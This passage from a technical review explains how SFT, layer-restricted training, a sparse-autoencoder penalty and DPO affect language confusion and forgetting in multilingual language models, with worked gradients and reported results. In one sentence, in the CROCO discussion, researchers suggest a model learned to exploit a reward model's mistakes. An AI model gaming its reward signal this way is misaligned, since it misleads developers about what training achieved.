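On-policy data are responses sampled from the model being trained, while off-policy data come from another source, such as a person, a translation or a different model. Lee and colleagues' pairs are off-policy. Choo and colleagues' pairs are on-policy at the start of training but become less so as the model changes.

The difference matters for catastrophic forgetting. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, science questions and tool use. They compared SFT on fixed answers with reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own current responses. At similar performance on the new task, SFT caused more forgetting. The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original model π₀ and the trained model π on the new task's prompts:

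KL(π₀‖π) = Σ π₀(y) log(π₀(y) / π(y))

The sum runs over all possible responses y. It is zero if the two models give every response the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities diverge. A curve based on this quantity explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models. In a small image-recognition experiment, where several labels counted as correct, the researchers could calculate which correct labels were closest to the original model's behaviour. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT can therefore preserve old abilities if the training answers are close to what the model would have produced, which is a reason to train on a clean answer from the model itself rather than a translated one.

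Sampling responses once before training may not be enough to limit forgetting. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) used SFT to train Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models on their own correct responses, generated before training. These models still forgot more than models trained with reinforcement learning. Generating new responses at the start of each pass through the data reduced forgetting substantially. A lower learning rate also reduced it, but the models learned less of the new task.

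In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) tested how the source of the training data affects both SFT and DPO. They used two multilingual models, EuroLLM 9B and a 3B Aya model. Each model wrote 64 responses to each of 20,000 prompts in each of seven European languages, and a separate reward model scored their quality. The chosen response had the highest score. The rejected response had the score closest to two standard deviations below the average, because earlier work in English had found that this trained models better than using the worst response.

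SFT on the original answers and their translations lowered scores on language and knowledge tests in 27 of 28 settings, by up to 11.3 points. DPO on a model's own pairs never lowered a score by more than 1.3 points. It raised EuroLLM's scores in 10 of 14 settings and changed the Aya model's scores by at most 0.6 points. The researchers then trained EuroLLM on the Aya model's responses instead. The table gives the average change in EuroLLM's scores after training on all seven languages together.

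| Training method | EuroLLM's own responses | Aya's responses |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the highest-scoring response | 0.0 | −6.8 |
| DPO on pairs | +0.4 | +0.2 |

The source of the data made a large difference to SFT and almost none to DPO. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott conclude that DPO's gains require on-policy data, but a gap of 0.2 points is weak support. The Aya model is also much smaller than EuroLLM, so some of the loss under SFT may come from worse answers. Even when trained with SFT on its own best responses, the Aya model lost up to 10.6 points. The SFT runs also used a learning rate 40 times higher than the DPO runs, which could explain part of the difference between the methods.

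These pairs ranked general quality, not language adherence, but one experiment used pairs that mixed languages. Scores held up best when the prompt was in the same language as the chosen response. Matching the prompt to the rejected response's language, or choosing the prompt's language at random, lowered scores in most languages, by up to 4.7 points in French.

Generating new pairs during training did not help in the researchers' one test of it. On Danish tasks, DPO on a fixed set of pairs gained about 0.6 points, while DPO on continually generated new pairs stayed within 0.2 points of the original model. The researchers suggest that the model learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes. They used only 16 responses per prompt for the new pairs, so the comparison is inconclusive.

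Choo and colleagues used off-policy answers from Bactrian-X for SFT, but trained with DPO and ORPO on the model's own responses. If SFT causes more forgetting in their experiment, the cause could be the training method, the source of the answers, or both.

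## Supervised fine-tuning on answers in the target language

SFT is the simplest of the three methods because it needs only prompts and clean answers. It works well at preventing answers written entirely in the wrong language, but less well at preventing stray words from another language. This is because of how its loss, the quantity that training reduces, treats tokens that are not in the training answer.

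### What one training step does

For a prompt x and a training answer y, the SFT loss is

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The sum runs over every position t in the answer. Each term contains the probability the model assigns to the answer's next token, given the prompt and the answer's earlier tokens. The loss is zero if all these probabilities are 1, and it grows as they fall.

In terms of the tokens' scores z, the loss at a single position is −z_y + log Σ e^(z_k), where y is the token in the training answer. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes with each score:

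∂L/∂z_j = p_j − 1 for the token in the training answer

∂L/∂z_j = p_j for every other token

Training raises the score of the answer's token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to that token. It lowers the score of every other token in proportion to that other token's own probability.

Suppose that, at one position in a Korean answer, the model gives a probability of 0.60 to the right Korean token, 0.22 to an English token, and 0.01 to each of 18 other tokens. The table shows a step of size 1 applied directly to the scores.

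| Token | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean token in the training answer | 60% | +0.40 | 71.6% |
| English token | 22% | −0.22 | 14.1% |
| 18 other tokens together | 18% | −0.01 each | 14.3% |

Real training takes much smaller steps and changes the weights, which also affect the scores at other positions. The numbers are invented, but the risk is realistic. Marchisio and colleagues found that the English word "called" had a 22% chance of being sampled in one of Command R's Chinese answers.

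### Whether SFT penalises wrong-language tokens

Lee and colleagues attribute language confusion partly to SFT and similar training, which they say raises the probability of correct tokens without explicitly penalising mixed languages. The SFT loss has no term for the wrong language, but it penalises wrong-language tokens implicitly, in proportion to how probable they are. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, raising the probability of a Korean token lowers that of an English alternative.

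This makes it effective against answers that begin in the wrong language. If the model gives an English first token a probability of 0.90 and the right Korean one 0.05, the same step of size 1 lowers the English token's probability to about 0.67 and raises the Korean token's to about 0.24.

The penalty is much weaker for rare errors. If the Korean token already has a probability of 95% and an English one has 0.1%, the step lowers the English token only to 0.095%, nearly all of it because the Korean token's probability rises. Yet a 0.1% chance of a stray word at each of 200 positions would spoil 18% of answers if the software sampled from the whole vocabulary. Nucleus sampling would remove many of these tokens, but not those at positions where the model has several plausible ways to continue.

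The penalty also doesn't depend on the token's language. If the token with a probability of 0.22 were a good Korean synonym, its score would fall just as much. The two cases differ only over many examples, because other training answers will contain the synonym and raise its probability again, while clean answers never contain the English word. If some answers contain stray English, SFT makes the model more likely to produce it.

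SFT does not penalize the model for staying in the wrong language after a switch. In the loss, each token's probability depends on the earlier tokens of the training answer, which are all in the right language, so the model gets no practice in returning to Korean after writing an English word. In use, the model predicts from its own earlier tokens instead, and one wrong word can lead to more.

Lee and colleagues also measured loss during pretraining, the stage before instruction tuning, for SmolLM2 and OLMo2, two families of small open models. They compared the loss on Korean responses with the loss on versions that had other languages mixed in. Both losses fell as pretraining went on, and they conclude that the models did not learn to disfavour mixing. This is weak evidence, because a mixed response can still be mostly Korean, so a model that gets better at Korean will have a lower loss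 on both. A preference against mixing would show in the gap between the two losses, whether or not both fell. Pretraining text is also not a set of clean Korean answers, so the result cannot show what SFT on such answers would do.

### The Command R experiment

Marchisio and colleagues tested SFT by training the base version of Command R in two ways. In the first, they used only English data for SFT and then for preference tuning. In the second, 10% of the SFT data and 50% of the preference data were multilingual. Most of the multilingual data was machine-translated from two instruction collections, Dolly and ShareGPT.

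| Model | Monolingual LPR | Cross-lingual LPR | Monolingual WPR | Cross-lingual WPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 86.2 | 1.1 | 98.7 | 100.0 |
| English SFT | 77.8 | 78.3 | 96.2 | 91.7 |
| English SFT, then preference tuning | 74.3 | 85.7 | 90.9 | 87.4 |
| Multilingual SFT | 98.3 | 78.2 | 95.5 | 90.0 |
| Multilingual SFT, then preference tuning | 98.9 | 89.4 | 93.4 | 86.9 |

English SFT lowered the monolingual LPR by 8.4 points on average, but the effect varied by language. Arabic fell from 94.9% to 54.1% and Korean from 94.2% to 66.7%, while Italian rose from 74.0% to 96.0% and Chinese from 68.1% to 82.0%. When multilingual data made up a tenth of the mixture, 14 of the 15 languages reached at least 96.8%, including Arabic at 99.7%. Indonesian reached only 90.0%, perhaps partly because the detector confuses it with Malay.

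On cross-lingual prompts, the two kinds of SFT did equally well on average. Marchisio and colleagues suggest this is because all of these prompts are in English, so the model mainly has to learn to follow English instructions such as "Reply in French". Results for individual languages differed, however. Compared with English SFT, multilingual SFT raised the cross-lingual LPR from 70.0% to 89.1% in Arabic but lowered it from 77.7% to 62.4% in German.

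Multilingual SFT did not reduce stray words. Monolingual WPR was 95.5%, slightly below English SFT and about three points below the base model. In Japanese, it fell from 100% for the base model to 86.6%. Either a weak penalty on rare tokens or a training mixture that was 90% English could explain these results, and the experiment cannot distinguish between them.

Preference tuning then changed the monolingual results only slightly. LPR rose by 0.6 points and WPR fell by 2.1 points. Across five evaluations of the finished Command R, monolingual LPR ranged from 98.3% to 98.8% and WPR from 95.1% to 96.5%. The rise in LPR is therefore about what chance could produce, but the fall in WPR is larger than its range across the five evaluations.

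On monolingual prompts, the share of responses with neither kind of error (LPR × WPR) averaged 86.8% for the base model, 94.4% after multilingual SFT and 92.9% after preference tuning. In Russian, preference tuning lowered the share from 99.0% to 91.8%. On cross-lingual prompts, it raised the average from 74.1% to 79.4%, despite the extra stray words. The averages cover the six languages for which the WPR of these models is reported (Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Chinese).

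Marchisio and colleagues never name their preference algorithm, so DPO is only a plausible guess. They discuss DPO only when they try to explain the fall in WPR. Other researchers had found that DPO can make both the chosen and the rejected responses less likely, and Marchisio and colleagues suggest that rare tokens could gain probability as common ones lose it. They also give no reasoning or knowledge scores for the tuned models, so the experiment shows the effect of SFT on language adherence but not on accuracy.

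### How SFT can change accuracy

SFT raises the probability of every token in the training answer, but only a few of these tokens determine the language. Once an answer has begun in Korean, most later tokens affect its wording, tone, length and order of ideas.

These side effects are larger the more the training answer differs from what the model would have written. Suppose the model gives the tokens of a translated answer an average probability of 0.30, because it would have phrased nearly everything differently. The average upward push is then 0.70 per token. For an answer that the model wrote itself, with an average probability of 0.80, the push is only 0.20, which is another reason to use on-policy data.

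The length of the training answers matters because each one ends with a special end token, which SFT trains the model to predict like any other token. If a model normally needs 300 tokens to work through a problem and the training answers stop after 60, SFT teaches it to stop early. The order of the reasoning can also matter, since a model trained on answers that give the result before the explanation may commit to a result before working it out.

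SFT can also improve accuracy if the training answers have a better format than the model's own. None of the experiments discussed here separates the effects of style, length and format from those of language, so these are only possible explanations of how SFT could change accuracy. SFT does not always reduce accuracy, since Lee and colleagues found no significant loss on a Korean question test. Still, concern about such losses has led researchers to look for ways to limit what SFT can change. Choo and colleagues change only the tokens at error-prone positions. Others keep the ordinary SFT loss but train only part of the network, or add a penalty aimed at the unwanted language.

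### Training only the last layers

Nie and colleagues found that English tokens dominate a model's early and middle layers, and that target-language tokens replace them only near the end. Tamo and colleagues later found a similar pattern in Qwen3 32B. They used the logit lens to translate the internal state after each layer into words, and words in the target language became common only after layer 55 of 64. Between layers 6 and 55, the internal states for a prompt and its translation were very similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 for English and French (1 means the states point in the same direction).

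If the last layers determine the output language, training only those layers might correct it without affecting the model's knowledge and reasoning. Tamo and colleagues therefore trained only the last two layers of Qwen3 32B and the last layer of BLOOM 7.1B, freezing the rest. The trained layers hold 1.5 billion parameters in Qwen3, just under 5% of the total, and 0.5 billion in BLOOM, about 7%, although the paper describes the trained share as 3 to 5%.

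The researchers used about 2,000 training examples from the business subjects of MMLU, in Spanish, French, Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. The instructions were in English, but the question, a worked line of reasoning and the answer were in the target language. They used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to check that the answers were correct. They then tested the models on other MMLU subjects, on the maths problems of MGSM and on XQuAD, where the model must find an answer in a passage.

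The next table shows the results for Qwen3 32B. Each cell gives the share of responses in the target language, followed by the task score, both as percentages. "Mixed" means English instructions with a question in the target language.

| Test and prompt | Before training | All layers trained | Last two layers trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM, monolingual | 65.6 / 66.6 | 99.5 / 90.5 | 99.2 / 86.8 |
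| MGSM, mixed | 6.8 / 57.0 | 95.0 / 87.0 | 98.6 / 84.6 |
| MMLU, mixed | 8.4 / 60.5 | 99.9 / 78.8 | 99.6 / 74.4 |
| XQuAD, monolingual | 81.1 / 55.5 | 100 / 57.6 | 99.8 / 55.9 |
| XQuAD, mixed | 11.0 / 52.7 | 100 / 51.9 | 100 / 53.5 |
| XQuAD, with distracting English text | 42.0 / 15.8 | 76.0 / 17.8 | 97.6 / 18.1 |

Training two layers corrected the language about as well as training all of them, and clearly better when there was distracting English text. It scored 2 to 4 points lower than full training on MGSM and MMLU, but both versions scored far above the original model. Training randomly chosen layers instead reduced Qwen's task scores to between 0 and 1.7%. The choice of layers therefore mattered, although scores this low suggest that the training itself became unstable.

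The large gains in mathematics do not come mainly from better language adherence. On the English version of MGSM, Qwen already answered in English every time, yet full training raised its score from 66.0% to 97.2%, and training the last two layers raised it to 95.6%. The researchers cut off every response at 512 tokens, so the original model may often have run out of space. Alternatively, the scoring software may have failed to find its answer. Training on examples in a fixed format could solve either problem. The original scores probably understated the model's ability, so the improvement could hide a real loss of ability.

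Training the last two layers lowered Qwen's Hindi score on monolingual XQuAD from 29.5 to 17.1, and training all layers lowered it to 18.2. With mixed prompts, the score fell from 46.2 to 30.9 after training the last two layers and to 18.6 after training all layers. These losses don't show in the average across all languages because English and Spanish improved.

Training BLOOM's last layer raised the share of its monolingual MGSM responses in the target language from 34% to 100%. The model still solved only 3.6% of the problems, because answering in the right language did not give it the math ability it lacked.

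The method is also sensitive to its settings. Tamo and colleagues tried training between one and five of the last layers for between one and five passes through the data. After five passes, Qwen's accuracy on a sample of MMLU questions was 76.8% with two trained layers, 40.7% with three and 2.1% with four. The main text recommends training two layers, but the appendix recommends three. The MMLU scores reported for each language with two trained layers match those of the best run in this search. They chose the settings using the same questions they reported results on, which makes the MMLU result look somewhat better than it would on new questions.

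Some settings also reduced language adherence in English, which the training data did not include. With three layers trained for five passes, Qwen answered English questions in English only 29.8% of the time, compared with 98.1% with the recommended two layers. BLOOM's rate fell from 99.0% to 87.5% even at its recommended setting. Developers who use this method should add English examples to the training data and test the model in English.

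### Training an English-tuned model to use other languages

Many open models have learned tasks mainly from English examples. In *CoCo-CoLa*, Rahmati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) asked whether such models lack the knowledge to answer in other languages, or have it but answer in the wrong language. They trained three Llama models and Gemma 3 4B on short factual questions from Mintaka, a dataset with the same questions and answers in several languages. They used the English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish versions.

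Their measure, the CoCo-CoLa ratio ("correct concept, correct language"), is the number of correct answers in the question's language divided by the number of correct answers in either language. It covers only questions whose answer is written differently in English and in the question's language. They also report accuracy, accepting correct answers in either language.

After English SFT, Llama 3.1 8B answered 58.6% of the French questions correctly in either French or English, but only 12.3% of its correct answers were in French. After French SFT, it answered 66.0% correctly, and 87.5% of its correct answers were in French. Across the six languages other than English, the English-tuned model was slightly more accurate (56%) than the models tuned in each language (52%). Before any SFT, 54% of correct answers were in the target language. English SFT therefore taught the model the task well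 but also taught it to answer in English.

To find the layers responsible, Rahmati and colleagues compared how much SFT in each language had changed the weights. In most of the models, SFT in other languages changed the feed-forward parts of the final layers more than English SFT did. They then continued training the English-tuned models on the target language with only some layers unfrozen. The table gives the average CoCo-CoLa ratio over the six languages.

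| Model | English SFT | Early layers retrained | Final layers retrained | SFT of all layers in the target language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 12% | 49% | 82% | 91% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 15% | 59% | 85% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 76% | 91% | 90% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 15% | 78% | 92% | 92% |

Retraining the final layers came close to full SFT in three of the four models. It took half as long and used 65% of the memory. In Hindi, the two smaller Llama models answered more questions correctly than after full Hindi SFT, presumably because they kept what they had learned from the English examples. The final layers are therefore the best place to correct the language, but the early layers also had a considerable effect, especially in the larger models. The final layers here make up between about a third and a half of the network, a broader range than in Tamo and colleagues' experiment.

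A separate model for each language is inconvenient, so Rahmati and colleagues also retrained the final layers on all the languages at once, using only 200 examples per language. The ratio reached 78% and 79% in the two smaller Llama models and 87% in the other two. But accuracy in either language was lower than in the English-tuned models for all four, by 4 points (Llama 3.1 8B) to 12 points (Llama 3.2 3B).

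The trade-off is still clearly worthwhile for a user who needs the answer in the right language. Multiplying accuracy by the ratio gives a rough estimate of the share of questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in the language of the question. That share rose from about 6% after English SFT to about 45% after the multilingual retraining.

The experiment used short answers, often just a name, so it shows which language a model starts in but little about stray words in longer text. The ratio also excludes incorrect answers, whatever language they are in. Five of the six languages are European. The researchers chose the training settings on the English task and used them for every language. They note that a lower learning rate might reduce the bias towards English but could hurt performance on the task.

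### Penalising a language inside the model

Training fewer layers limits the side effects of SFT but does not strengthen SFT's weak penalty on rare wrong-language tokens. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a method that adds another penalty using sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rebuild a model's internal state from a small number of "features". For Qwen3 8B, each layer's autoencoder has about 64,000 features, of which only 50 or 100 are active at a time.

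To find features specific to one language, the researchers subtract each feature's average activation on text in all other languages from its average on text in that language, and keep the features with the largest difference. In responses that switched unexpectedly to Chinese, the Chinese feature grew stronger over the tokens before the switch and peaked at the switch. Subtracting this feature from the internal state just before the switch made the model switch less often. Removing an unrelated language's feature made almost no difference, so the Chinese feature seems to help cause the switch rather than only precede it.

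The training method adds this penalty to the ordinary SFT loss:

L_reduce = average of Σ max(0, f_s(x) − α_j)

Here f_s(x) is the strength of feature s before the autoencoder discards the weaker features, and α_j is the feature's usual strength in text in language j. The sum covers the features of the unwanted language, and the average covers training text in all other languages. If a Chinese feature usually has a strength of −2 in Korean text, a strength of 1 at some token adds 3 to the penalty, while a strength of −3 adds nothing. The penalty can therefore act at positions where a Chinese token is still improbable and the SFT gradient on it is close to zero.

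The researchers trained base versions of Qwen3 1.7B and 8B on about 110,000 or 210,000 examples. The table shows the share of responses that contain any text in the unwanted language, first after plain SFT and then after SFT with the penalty.

| Model and number of examples | Chinese | Russian | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, 210,000 | 0.81% → 0.22% | 0.19% → 0.03% | 0.36% → 0.00% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, 110,000 | 0.68% → 0.31% | 0.19% → 0.03% | 0.23% → 0.02% |
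| Qwen3 8B, 210,000 | 0.96% → 0.66% | 0.16% → 0.07% | 0.43% → 0.07% |
| Qwen3 8B, 110,000 | 0.83% → 0.62% | 0.17% → 0.07% | 0.25% → 0.05% |

The penalty more than halved the rate in ten of the twelve comparisons. The two exceptions were switches to Chinese in the 8B model, which fell by only about a quarter to a third. These were also the most frequent errors in the larger model. Adding GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method, after SFT worked less well in all but one comparison.

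The effect on accuracy was mixed. The next table gives the change in score, in points, relative to plain SFT on the 110,000-example set for Chinese.

| Test | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | +0.91 | −2.06 |
| HumanEval (programming) | −1.25 | +2.40 |
| Flores (translation) | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | +0.18 | −2.88 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.00 | +0.50 |
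| IFEval (following instructions) | −0.05 | +0.27 |
| MGSM (mathematics) | −2.06 | +0.42 |

The average change is −0.3 points for the smaller model and −0.2 for the larger one. The researchers conclude that the method preserves the models' abilities, and most of the changes could well be chance. The 8B model's fall on MMLU is less likely to be chance, because MMLU is a large test on which a loss of two points would usually exceed the sampling error. The comparison also starts from plain SFT, so it doesn't measure any loss from SFT itself.

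These tests did not cover English, the most common intruding language, and for most users this is the main gap. The same penalty could in principle target English features, but it might also suppress acceptable English terms. The method also requires a sparse autoencoder for the model being fine-tuned. Qwen has released them for seven of its models, but other developers would have to train their own. The penalty applies to the same clean training text as the SFT loss, so the model still isn't trained to return to the right language after a mistake.

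## Direct preference optimisation against wrong-language responses

SFT lowers the probability of a wrong-language token only as a side effect of raising that of the right one. DPO also trains on the wrong-language response. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced the method to replace a more complicated, two-step procedure. Developers first train a separate reward model on human preferences, then use reinforcement learning to make the language model produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

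### From a reward to a loss on pairs

Suppose a function r gives each response y to a prompt a reward. For language confusion, the reward could be 1 for a clean response and 0 for a confused one. Training should raise the average reward without moving the model π far from the reference model π_ref, the frozen copy of the starting model. For one prompt, the quantity to maximise is

Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π‖π_ref)

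Here KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y)), and the strength parameter β sets the penalty for leaving the reference model. The model that maximises this quantity has an exact formula:

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the two models:

r(y) = β log(π\*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z

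Substituting this into the first expression gives β log Z − β KL(π‖π\*). Only the KL term depends on π, and it reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π\*, so no other model does better.

Suppose a third of the reference model's responses to a prompt are confused. If clean responses earn a reward of 1 and confused ones 0, the best model gives clean responses 84.5% of the time when β is 1, 93.7% when β is 0.5 and 99.998% when β is 0.1. The clean responses keep their relative probabilities in every case, so in theory training against language confusion need not change anything else about the answers.

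To avoid needing a reward model, Rafailov and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model of preferences. It gives the probability that someone prefers the chosen response y_w to the rejected response y_l as σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)). Both responses answer the same prompt, so the β log Z terms cancel. Replacing the unknown π\* with the model in training gives the DPO loss:

L = −log σ(m), where m = β [log(π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)) − log(π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l))]

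The scaled margin m measures how much more the model favours the chosen response over the rejected one than the reference model does. Computing it requires only the probabilities the two models assign to the two responses, so the model doesn't have to generate text during training.

### The gradient weight and the strength parameter

Each training step raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, both with a weight of β σ(−m).

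| Scaled margin m | Loss | σ(−m) |
|---|---|---|
| −3 (pair ranked wrongly) | 3.05 | 0.95 |
| 0 (start of training) | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 3 (pair ranked correctly) | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The weight is largest for wrongly ranked pairs and shrinks as the ranking improves. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

"Wrongly ranked" refers to the change since the start of training, not to which response is more likely. Suppose the reference model gives a Korean answer a log-probability of −120 and its English version −80. Like every pair, this one starts with m = 0. With β = 0.1, m reaches 3 when the gap has narrowed from 40 to 10, and the pair then has almost no further effect on training. But the English answer is still about 22,000 times as likely as the Korean one. A low DPO loss therefore does not guarantee that the model will answer in the right language.

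A larger β makes the gradient weight σ(−m) shrink sooner. If the gap between the two log-probabilities has moved by 30, the weight is 0.05 with β = 0.1 but about 0.0000003 with β = 0.5. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people sometimes prefer the worse response, so the best margin is finite. A language detector always favours the clean response, so the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, whatever the value of β. Only the shrinking weight and the length of training limit how far the model moves.

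### When the clean answer becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends on the difference between the changes in the two responses' log-probabilities, so it can fall while both responses become less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the chosen response's probability. The table compares two possible results of training on the same pair with β = 0.1.

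| | Log-probability of chosen response | Log-probability of rejected response | Scaled margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −100 | −105 | 0 | 0.69 |
| With displacement | −110 | −145 | 3 | 0.05 |
| Without displacement | −95 | −130 | 3 | 0.05 |

With displacement, the chosen log-probability falls by 10 and the rejected one by 40. The difference is 30, and multiplying by 0.1 gives the margin of 3. The loss is the same as without displacement, although the clean answer is now about 22,000 times less likely.

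That figure can make the damage look larger than it is. If the answer has 200 tokens and the fall is spread evenly, the typical probability per token drops only from 61% to 58%. But if most of the fall occurs at one or two tokens, the model will probably choose a different token there.

When preference pairs are sampled from the model itself, the chosen responses have little room to become more likely. If a third of the responses to a prompt are confused, the clean ones already hold two-thirds of the probability. Removing all the confusion would make each clean response 1.5 times as likely, a rise of only 0.4 in log-probability, and the average over the model's clean responses cannot rise further. A margin of 3 requires the log-probability gap between chosen and rejected responses to widen by 30, so nearly all of that change has to come from making rejected responses less likely. Translated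 answers that the model would seldom write have much more room to become more likely.

Displacement is common in practice. *MaPPO* (2025) summarises several earlier studies in which DPO lowered the likelihood of the chosen response, and *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports the same effect on held-out test prompts.

### Where the lost probability goes

If both responses become less likely, others must become more likely. Razin and colleagues tested this with one-word responses, training three models on a single prompt at a time. Training Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 99% to as low as 3%, but much of the lost probability went to harmless variants such as "yes". Training it to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" lowered the probability of "Sure" from 98% to 39%, and the words that became more likely included "No" and "Never".

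The proposed explanation is geometric. A model stores a vector for each token and scores the token by how well that vector matches the model's internal state. Training the model to prefer one token over another moves this state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. If the two tokens mean nearly the same thing, the subtraction removes most of their shared meaning, and tokens that match what remains gain probability.

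For a Korean word and its English equivalent, the remainder could roughly represent "Korean" or merely "not English". If it represents "not English", Russian or Japanese tokens could also become more likely. This is an inference from the theory, since Razin and colleagues did not test languages.

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, describe another route, which they call the squeezing effect. Lowering one token's score moves most of the probability it loses to whichever token was already the most likely. The effect is strongest when the rejected token was improbable to begin with. For example, if a model is about to switch to English in a Korean answer, and training pushes down an improbable Russian token at that position, most of the Russian token's lost probability goes to the English token.

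| Token | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| English token | 60% | +0.60 | 70.9% |
| Right Korean token | 22% | +0.22 | 17.8% |
| Rejected Russian token | 1% | −0.99 | 0.2% |
| 17 other tokens together | 17% | +0.01 each | 11.1% |

The step reduces the Russian token's probability to nearly zero, but it also raises the English token's probability and lowers the Korean token's. In DPO, training on the chosen response also raises the Korean token's probability, but it does so directly at this position only if the chosen and rejected responses are identical up to that point.

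Ren and Sutherland observed squeezing in small Pythia and Qwen models trained on 5,000 preference pairs. Over eight passes through the data, the log-probability of text made from each position's most likely token rose from −113 to −63, while the other responses they tracked became less likely. Rejected responses sampled from the model should cause less squeezing than unlikely ones, which is another reason not to make rejected responses by inserting random foreign words.

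*OLA* provides evidence that stray third-language text becomes more common during post-training. Its prompts mix Korean and English, and the table gives the share of responses containing characters from other scripts, such as Russian, Japanese, Hindi or Arabic. The counts exclude Chinese characters because Korean sometimes uses them.

| Model | Training after the base model | Korean expected | English expected |
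|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo base | None | 0.24% | 0.38% |
| OLMo SFT | SFT | 1.88% | 0.64% |
| OLMo DPO | SFT, DPO | 7.77% | 3.45% |
| OLMo Instruct | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning | 10.25% | 3.45% |
| Qwen 2.5 base | None | 0.24% | 0.26% |
| Qwen 2.5 Instruct | SFT, reinforcement learning from human feedback | 2.00% | 0.26% |
| QwQ | Reinforcement learning with checkable answers | 9.42% | 0.51% |

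The most informative comparison is between OLMo before and after DPO. In Korean, the number of affected responses rose from 16 to 66 out of about 850, which is too large an increase to be due to chance. Response length alone could explain this fourfold rise only if the responses had become several times longer.

In one OLMo response, the word for "colonialism" appeared in a mixture of Cyrillic and Korean letters that approximates the Russian word. The word kept its meaning but changed script, which is consistent with probability moving to equivalent words in other languages. But *OLA* counted errors and did not track token probabilities, so it does not establish that displacement caused the errors. This DPO stage was also part of OLMo's general training as an assistant and was not meant to prevent language confusion. Command R's WPR also fell slightly after preference tuning, in line with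 the OLMo result.

### Remedies for likelihood displacement

The best-supported remedy adds the SFT loss on the chosen response, divided by its length |y_w|:

L = L_DPO − α log π(y_w) / |y_w|

With α = 1 and a 200-token answer, the total loss in the earlier example is 0.60 with displacement and 0.52 without it, so training now favours making the clean answer more likely.

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, tested this on school maths problems. They sampled solutions from Llama 2 70B and paired correct ones with incorrect ones. Plain DPO raised accuracy on the GSM8K test from 55.6% to 61.8%, while DPO with the added term reached 73.1% on the same pairs. The chosen solutions became less likely under plain DPO and more likely with the added term. Running SFT on the chosen solutions before plain DPO gave 60.3%, no better than plain DPO alone.

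SFT on the chosen solutions alone reached 65.2%, but it also made the incorrect solutions more likely, because correct and incorrect solutions share much of their text. The same could happen with clean and slightly confused answers, which is a reason to keep the rejected response in training. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) also reports better results with the added term than with plain DPO, on an unrelated task.

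Razin and colleagues found a case where removing similar pairs worked better than adding the term. They trained Llama 3 8B to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own responses, and in over 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals. DPO lowered the refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%, apparently because it made refusals in general less likely. The added term prevented the drop, but training only on the least similar 5% of pairs raised the refusal rate further.

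They measured similarity with the CHES score:

CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖²

H⁺ and H⁻ are the sums of the model's internal states over all positions in the chosen and rejected responses. In tests on general preference data, pairs with higher scores lowered the chosen response's probability more. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict how much this probability fell. High-scoring pairs often had a longer rejected response, and pairs sampled for language confusion probably would too.

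Filtering can leave too little training data when pairs are scarce. Keeping 5% of the roughly 2,800 Chinese pairs estimated earlier for Llama 3.1 8B would leave 140. Razin and colleagues got similar results when they kept up to 15% of their pairs, but keeping more brought the problem back.

Changes in response probabilities during training support stopping early. In *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), the chosen response's log-probability rose slowly and then fell, while the rejected response's fell throughout. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) explains that the later stages are riskier because the rejected response has already become improbable, so pushing it down further causes more squeezing. Developers could therefore track the chosen log-probability on held-out pairs and stop when it starts to fall. These studies do not show whether a model would have learned to keep to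 the target language by then.

The evidence for using smaller steps is weaker. Razin and colleagues assume extremely small steps in their theory and still predict displacement, so reducing the step size cannot remove the cause. Smaller steps can limit how far the model moves in a fixed number of steps, and they make it easier to stop training at the right time. None of the experiments discussed here isolates the effect of step size on language confusion.

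Ren and Sutherland's remedy is to run SFT on both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO. This makes the rejected responses more probable, so lowering their probability during DPO causes less squeezing. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT as judge preferred this model's answers to those of a model trained the usual way 69% of the time, and Claude preferred them 60% of the time. For language confusion, this would mean first training the model to produce wrong-language responses. Sampling the rejected responses from the model itself achieves much the same effect without that risk.

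### Assigning blame within a long answer

DPO compares whole responses, without marking which part of a rejected answer was at fault, so this has to be inferred during training. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

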